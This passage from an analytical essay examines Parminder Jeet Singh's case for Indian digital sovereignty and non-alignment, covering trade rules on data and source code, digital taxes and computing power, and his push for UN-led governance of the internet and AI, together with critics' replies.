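His view of the cost has changed too. In 2018 he thought the obstacles were more conceptual and political than financial, since data systems were quicker and cheaper to build than telecom networks. In September 2023 he told Lele, in *Sovereign in AI*, that computing demands had become so intensive that "you can't buy it", and that computing would become a grid like electricity. India depended on Amazon or Microsoft for computing. He wanted the government's planned AI centres to focus on public computing that small businesses could use. Lele put the government's planned spending on AI at about $200 million, a tiny fraction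 of what either company invests.

### Non-alignment between the US and China

The foreign-policy side of the programme dates from a column of 1 July 2019, *India Should Aim for a Digital Nonalignment* (Singh, 2019). Singh saw the digital world splitting in two, citing the US blacklisting of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and its blocking of Alibaba's takeover of the payments firm MoneyGram. He expected that every other country would have to choose one side as its main supplier and would become locked in.

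Digital non-alignment takes its name from the Cold War policy of joining neither bloc. In the column, which IT for Change republished, Singh explains that it means spending money and political effort to avoid depending closely on either the US or China. Open technical standards and compulsory data sharing would let countries combine products from different suppliers. Non-aligned countries would cooperate, including European ones if they were willing. India would build its own industry and later offer other countries a less extractive service than the US or China does.

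Singh's prediction of a split has held up well. An analysis from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on chips, computing power and critical minerals that admits countries based on their geopolitical alignment. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival AI cooperation body aimed at the Global South.

India has not stayed between the two. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* criticises India for siding with the United States at its own AI summit and missing a chance to build an alliance in the Global South. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation at the summit, urged countries to pursue "a sovereign AI capability". Singh might use the same phrase, but he wants countries to rely less on US companies.

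### Trade rules and data flows

Singh opposes e-commerce rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) because he thinks the US-led camp wanted them to secure the free movement of data. In the Commonwealth paper he argues that software already trades well in a global market and needs no new treaty. Since no law had settled who held the rights to the data, a treaty that let companies take it anywhere would in effect settle the matter in their favour.

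Such a treaty could also stop governments from requiring companies to keep data in the country. Singh counts that requirement as a form of layer separation, because it keeps the data under the law of the people it describes. He concluded that developing countries should build their industries first and avoid negotiating until they had clarified who owns data.

The premises do not fully support that conclusion, since a government could join the talks and bargain for exceptions. Mukherjee reported in *India should join e-commerce talks at WTO* (2019), published the day before Singh's non-alignment column, that most Indian business and export councils feared staying out would harm trade with the US and the EU. She also objected that India's draft e-commerce policy did not define "community data". Singh praised the same draft the next day for using the concept.

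India stayed out of the separate talks that 77 WTO members had begun that year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, India has argued at the WTO that freer data flows strengthen established platforms, a position close to Singh's. In October 2023 the United States withdrew support for WTO proposals on data flows and source code (the instructions programmers write to create software), saying it wanted room to review its policy. The reversal helps Singh's case because the country whose companies stood to gain most had decided that the rules might limit its own policy choices.

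India then moved in the opposite direction. Of its 21 trade agreements, only those with Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had included a digital chapter, and ORF America's *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India's Digital Trade* describes both as limited or non-binding. The agreement India signed with Britain in July 2025 is firmer. Under Article 12.7, neither government may demand a company's source code as a condition of doing business. techUK's *UK-India Free Trade Agreement* welcomes the article as protection for source code and algorithms.

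A column in The Hindu on 2 August 2025 attacked the agreement. According to the summary in Vajiram & Ravi's *What Has Been Missed is India's Digital Sovereignty* (2025), the columnist argued that India had given up its long-defended right to inspect foreign software before anything goes wrong. The columnist also objected to giving British firms equal access to open government data, which has become valuable for training AI. The argument resembles Singh's, but the summary doesn't name the columnist, so Singh may not have written the column.

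According to Rediff's *India-UK Trade Pact*, government minister Jitin Prasada defended the agreement in December 2025 by pointing to its exceptions for government procurement, critical infrastructure, regulators, courts and bodies that certify products. He said the agreement had no articles on data localisation, only a provision to review the subject along with cross-border data flows. *UK-India CETA Chapter 12 Digital Trade*, from Britain's Department for Business and Trade, lists "provisions" on both subjects, which fits his account if the department means the review clause.

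The exceptions are substantial. A central bank that buys an AI system, as in Singh's example, could still insist on seeing the code. But Vajiram & Ravi's *Balancing Code and Commerce in U.K. Trade Compact*, a summary of the case for the agreement, says that regulators keep access only for specific investigations or court proceedings. India therefore loses the ability to inspect private software routinely, so a regulator may never find the fault that would justify an investigation. The complaint about government data is weaker, because the duty covers only what India chooses to publish.

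India has also retreated on digital taxation. In a 2019 column, Singh complained that Uber took 25% of every payment without even having to be in India. The country's "equalisation levies" taxed foreign digital companies in roughly that position, but the government dropped the 2% levy on e-commerce in August 2024 and the 6% levy on online advertising in early 2025. Tech Policy Press' *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty* reports both changes and describes how trade negotiations conflict with sovereignty.

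### Costs, conglomerates and state power

Protection costs money, and users bear part of the burden through higher prices or worse services. Singh comes close to accepting this in the 2019 column, where he allowed that the services India could offer other countries might at first be "less shiny" than American or Chinese ones. He asked whether it would matter if a city took two years instead of one to organise its food business digitally. It probably would not matter for food delivery, but a year's delay matters more in AI, where a hospital or bank could be using a much weaker system than its foreign counterparts.

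The gains may also go to India's own conglomerates. Singh's 2020 paper shows one of them, Reliance, copying Alibaba's method of taking over small shops' supply lines. He warned in 2018 that digitalisation tends to favour formal businesses over informal ones, and he would regulate domestic monopolies too. That safeguard is sound in principle, but a government that has spent years building up national champions has little reason to break them up.

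The technology researcher Jai Vipra argues that a government's freedom over its own people is not sovereignty. A 2024 Indian government advisory shows the difference. It told companies to get permission before releasing AI models, but the government withdrew that requirement 15 days later after criticism. *Towards AI sovereignty* (2025) treats the episode as typical of a policy that lacks a coherent strategy and often reacts to the government's political interests, such as how chatbots describe certain politicians. The rule would have given officials more control over which AI models Indians could use, but no more computing power or bargaining strength abroad. Singh's answer would be community rights and widely distributed ownership of AI. Yet he also wants a "single anchor in the government" for digital strategy, and that office could use its powers in the same way.

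### Data or computing power

Singh built most of his programme on data, but a country also needs computing power, and others can withhold it. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, Pax Silica already decides who may buy computing power. A country could have full rights over its data and still lack the machines to process it.

In 2020 Singh ranked data first and computing power second among the inputs to AI. He expected useful AI to be specific to each sector, and doubted that OpenAI's plan for one general system was feasible. If he had been right, control over Indian traffic or health records would have given India a strong bargaining position. Instead, companies built general-purpose models, trained largely on material from the internet, that work across many sectors without such records.

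In the same paper, Singh warned, more accurately, that once the leading firms were far enough ahead in AI, open access to data would mostly benefit them, because newcomers would lack the computing power to use it. Local data still matters for tasks such as handling Indian languages, and Tech Policy Press lists computing power and the shortage of multilingual datasets among the obstacles to India building its own models. But a country can do little with its data without a capable model and the computers to run it. Public computing, the proposal Singh stressed in 2023, is now the more urgent part of his programme, though India would still have to buy most of the chips from companies in the American bloc.

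## Why he wants global digital and AI rules made at the UN

A country with its own data centres and AI companies is still subject to rules that others write, such as the terms on which data crosses borders. Singh wants governments to write those rules together at the UN. He developed his arguments in speeches and submissions between 2010 and 2016, mostly about the internet, though by the end he was applying them to AI.

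### Who decides now and who should

Singh argues that global digital policy already exists, although no global body makes it. In *CSTD Session on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues*, a speech to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, Singh (2012) traced this policy to three sources. Companies such as Google and Facebook settle important questions on their own. They also build American law into their products, which carries it abroad. Rich countries agree on principles among themselves, and these then spread to everyone else.

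These policies affect who gains wealth and power from the technology, and they are hard to reverse once people have invested in the results. Because policy can end in the use of state force, Singh wants only those with democratic authority to make it, and corporations have none. Four days before that speech, in *CSTD meeting on enhanced cooperation*, he asked whether supporters of "equal footing" wanted Google or Microsoft to vote on policy alongside governments. *India for UN Body to Resolve Internet Governance Issues* (Arora, 2013) quotes him as saying that neither "a Google or an IT for Change" (his own organisation) should vote.

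If a body works by consensus, giving companies an equal say also lets any one of them block a rule it dislikes. Singh would deny companies and other non-governmental groups this veto. This part of the argument wouldn't apply to a multistakeholder body that decided by majority, but it describes NETmundial-style "rough consensus" fairly well.

He concludes that governments should decide global digital and AI rules, after open consultation, in a body where every country has a seat, and that only the UN or something like it qualifies. Singh (2016) made the practical case in *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* by asking which forum a developing country can turn to if it objects to how a global company handles its people's data.

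Singh's favourite comparison is with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Governments on its digital policy committee make the decisions after long discussion with business, engineers and civil society. By 2012 the OECD had drawn up principles for internet policymaking that it wanted non-members to accept too. Singh thought those countries should help write them. He also complained that campaigners who praised the OECD's procedure condemned a similar one at the UN. His charge of inconsistency is partly fair, but most OECD members are democracies, so a campaigner can trust governments to decide there and still doubt a body where China and Russia have seats.

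### India's 2011 proposal

In *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies* (2011), Dushyant Singh, an Indian member of parliament, asked the General Assembly on 26 October 2011 to create the committee. Its members would be fifty states, chosen for regional balance, and they would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year. Four advisory groups, for civil society, business, international organisations, and technical and academic experts, would meet just before or after the committee. The IGF would also contribute.

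The committee would develop international policies, help countries negotiate treaties, settle disputes and manage crises. It would report to the General Assembly, but could only make recommendations. The UN's regular budget would pay for most of this, and fees from domain-name registration would finance a research wing. The committee would also "coordinate and oversee" the technical bodies that run the internet, such as ICANN, and this task caused most of the trouble. The design fell short of Singh's own standard, because only about a quarter of UN members would have had a seat at any one time.

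Singh (2012) describes the origins of CIRP in *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from*. IT for Change first asked for a similar body at a UN meeting in December 2010. In September 2011 it helped organise a workshop in Rio de Janeiro for officials and campaigners from India, Brazil and South Africa. The paper it presented there, *A Development Agenda in Internet Governance*, proposed a UN committee under the name India later used. Singh says officials of the three governments surprised the organisers by drafting the workshop's recommendations among themselves on the last day. He rejects the suggestion that a small organisation hoodwinked experienced diplomats, and allows only that IT for Change's role "could have been catalytic here and there". His own chronology suggests that IT for Change played a larger part, at least in the committee's design.

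Singh (2012) defended the plan in a newspaper column on 17 May 2012, *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control*. He argued that India wanted only to move the oversight the United States already exercised to an international body, "nothing more nothing less". Five days later, in his speech to the UN commission, he suggested removing that oversight function from the plan. He accepted that 50 or 100 governments using ordinary UN procedures might be ill-suited to overseeing a technical system, and preferred a lighter body, much like the oversight board he proposed in 2013.

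### How India changed its mind

India had few allies by the time it made the proposal. Abraham, Batra and colleagues report in *India's Contribution to Internet Governance Debates* that hostile reactions to the Rio recommendations forced Brazil and South Africa to reconsider their support. Singh's more innocent explanation is that there was no time to prepare a joint statement.

Opposition also grew in India. At an industry federation's event in New Delhi in September 2012, business representatives, members of parliament and civil-society groups urged the government to withdraw the plan (Prasad, 2012, *India's Move to Regulate Web Faces Opposition*). Index on Censorship (2012) reported that in October a telecoms minister, Sachin Pilot, signalled that the government was backing away from the plan. At the next IGF, in Baku, the communications minister, Kapil Sibal, spoke in favour of the multistakeholder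 approach.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction to a difference between two ministries. The foreign ministry, which represented India at UN meetings, kept arguing that governments should make the final decisions. The communications ministry, which dealt regularly with companies and other groups at home, was more open to sharing those decisions, but it also moved towards the foreign ministry's view from 2014.

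The Government of India later went further. In comments on a draft outline for the UN's 2025 review of WSIS, it asked for "multilateral" to be replaced with "multistakeholder" in the paragraph on internet governance. It called the older wording outdated but made an exception for national security. Singh thus lost the support of the government that had taken his idea to the General Assembly.

### Mueller's objections

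Milton Mueller, a Georgia Institute of Technology professor who heads the Internet Governance Project, was among the more careful critics. In the project's *A United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies* (2011), he conceded that the committee was not an attempt to seize regulatory power, since "Recommendations are not laws." In an earlier post, he had also accepted that developing countries had good reason to be dissatisfied with how enhanced cooperation had been handled.

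Mueller did not accept that governments speak for their people. In an Internet Governance Project interview, he argued that when India demanded access to BlackBerry messages, it represented the security interests of the Indian state and not those of Indian users. Singh concedes that governments represent people imperfectly, but replies that this is a reason to improve democracy, not to give private interests a vote. That is a good reason not to let corporations vote, but it does not show that an Indian or Chinese diplomat will defend users against surveillance.

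Mueller also doubted that states were the right units for governing a network. He said the people who run the networks make most of the real decisions, and that a system can be built around users and suppliers or around governments, but not both. Singh replies by separating technical questions from policy ones. He wants to keep the distributed system for names and technical standards, which he thinks a slow bureaucracy would damage, but he argues that engineers have no special claim to settle tax, competition, privacy and cultural policy. This is one of Singh's better replies, although the original proposal blurred the distinction by including technical oversight. Mueller called it "very unintelligent" to leave that ambiguity open.

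The two also disagree about consultation. Mueller recalled that some governments at the WSIS thought it generous to give civil society one five-minute speech at the end of the day, after most delegates had left. Singh replied that India's four advisory groups offered more than any existing global public policy body, and he challenged critics to name a better model. Anja Kovacs of the Internet Democracy Project told Arora that including outsiders in decisions also discourages "back-door bargaining between governments". Advisory groups that meet alongside a committee would not necessarily prevent such bargaining.

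Mueller's example was about surveillance, but free-expression campaigners also worried about how governments would use more power over online speech. Singh thinks people should fight censorship mainly at the national level, and he presented India's plan as an alternative to more authoritarian ones from China and Russia. He adds that the World Health Organization has not taken control of national health policies, and that a UN digital agency would need all its members to agree to a treaty. But if every government must agree, any one of them can protect its companies from regulation, so the US government could gain the veto that Singh denies to Google.

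### The UN working groups

Singh pursued the same aims in two groups set up under the UN commission. In the group on improving the IGF, India and IT for Change wanted the forum to produce more than discussion. India proposed that the forum choose key policy questions each year and send reports with concrete options to other UN bodies. In May 2012 Singh praised the group's "good results" and asked for a second group like it. By October he was writing that powerful countries and their allies had blocked the main reform.

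Two successive groups worked on the second subject, enhanced cooperation, and Singh was a civil-society participant in the later one, from 2016. By then he wanted a full UN agency, because he thought a committee could not do enough research for developing countries. The agency's early tasks would include helping to negotiate the framework convention he had proposed in 2013, and ICANN's income could help fund it.

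He objected to three alternatives. The UN's telecommunications agency had a technical mandate and was not open enough. The IGF let people advise governments but gave governments no way to make policy. Leaving each issue to the agency for its sector would miss features common to all sectors, such as platforms and algorithmic decisions. His last objection is reasonable, though a central agency would still have to share responsibility for most of its subjects with health, labour or trade bodies.

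The group ended in January 2018 without agreeing on recommendations. It included 20 governments and five representatives from each of several other groups. Singh could take its failure as proof that equal participation lets opponents block a decision, but the governments also disagreed among themselves, so a body of governments alone might have done no better.

### ICANN after the American handover

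In 2016 the United States gave up its role in approving changes to the root zone, in what is known as the IANA (Internet Assigned Numbers Authority) transition. Singh welcomed this but thought it incomplete, because ICANN was still a California non-profit under American law. He attached to his 2016 submission a statement on this by eight Indian organisations, including IT for Change. The Just Net Coalition and the Association for Progressive Communications, which were on opposite sides of the 2014 split, both supported the statement.

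The organisations cited lawsuits in the United States over the .xxx and .africa domains, and an attempt by American litigants to seize Iran's .ir. They also warned that a US drug-industry group could use its control of .pharmacy to spread American patent standards. They offered four remedies:

- ICANN could become an international body under international law, with its existing procedures intact.
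- Its policy body, its operating company and the keeper of the root zone could sit in three different countries.
- ICANN could keep a fully equipped office abroad and move there automatically if an American authority interfered.
- The US government could grant it immunity, as it had for an international fertiliser centre.

The last two would have let ICANN stay in California, so the demand was milder than it sounds. The evidence for it was also weaker, since an American court had rejected the attempt to seize .ir and much of the rest concerned what courts might do in future. ICANN remains under American jurisdiction.

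### From the 2015 review to the Global Digital Compact

Singh had hoped that the ten-year review of the WSIS in 2015 would settle the form of the new UN body. The Just Net Coalition welcomed a preparatory document's commitment to a "democratic multistakeholder model", which fit its view that companies may be consulted. At the review, governments extended the IGF's mandate for ten years and asked for the second working group on enhanced cooperation, but they created no new policy body.

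In 2018 the UN secretary-general appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Alibaba's co-founder, Jack Ma. Its 2019 report offered three models, including a stronger IGF but not the intergovernmental agency Singh wanted. In 2021 the coalition organised an open letter against a subsequent plan for a high-level multistakeholder body, arguing that Big Tech would dominate the body. *Rescuing Our Common Agenda from the Post-Democratic Abyss*, published in IT for Change's magazine Bot Populi, similarly attacked rule-making by the powerful, singling out the OECD's principles on AI and the G7's on digital trade.

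The Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted at a UN summit in September 2024, gave this camp part of what it wanted. During preparations for the summit, IT for Change asked for a high-level working group that would report to the General Assembly and recommend binding global rules for data. It also wanted a tax on the money Big Tech makes from society's data, and a clear separation between the roles of governments and companies. Governments agreed to a working group on data governance, but placed it under the UN commission where Singh had spent years, and asked the group for a multistakeholder dialogue and recommendations.

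For the 20-year review of the WSIS in 2025, IT for Change wanted "a new social contract for our digital future". Besides its change of wording, India asked for stable UN funding for the IGF and for recommendations that could feed into official decisions. This was close to what India and IT for Change had sought in 2011. That December, the General Assembly made the IGF permanent but did not create a digital agency.

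### AI

Singh's 2016 submission used AI as an example of why an intergovernmental forum was needed, an argument he had already made about the internet. He noted that even programmers could not explain some systems' results and that British members of parliament had urged their government to act. Without such a forum, he wrote, the world had to look to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had just founded to develop best practices. He thought that "democratic political mechanisms" should do this work instead.

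The more detailed demands on AI come from IT for Change and are not necessarily Singh's. In its submission before the 2024 summit, the organisation called for a binding international framework with compulsory assessments of risks to human rights and peace, before and after companies deploy a system. It also called for developing countries to share in the revenue from AI that uses public data, and for a ban on letting machines launch nuclear weapons. In 2026 Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk* added a precautionary approach and "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations under which the countries and companies that gained most would carry more of the burden.

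The UN has created something more modest. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel resembles the research wing in India's 2011 plan, and the dialogue includes every country, as Singh wanted. But neither can make binding rules, and companies take part in the dialogue alongside governments, which makes it closer to the IGF than to the agency he proposed. Bot Populi's list of groups the dialogue should bring together included governments, civil society, academia and engineers, but not companies.

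The United States opposes going further. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. This is a harder test for Singh's plan than any dispute over ICANN was, because several of the leading AI developers are American. A treaty would probably be weak if it needed American consent, and without that consent it would not bind the government with the most power over those companies. Other countries could still enforce common rules in their own markets, but the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, had warned in the debate over the 2011 proposal that the United States regularly ignored rulings of the World Court and the World Trade Organization. The United States was among more than 90 countries, including China, that endorsed the declaration from India's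 AI summit in 2026, but that declaration relies on "industry-led voluntary measures".
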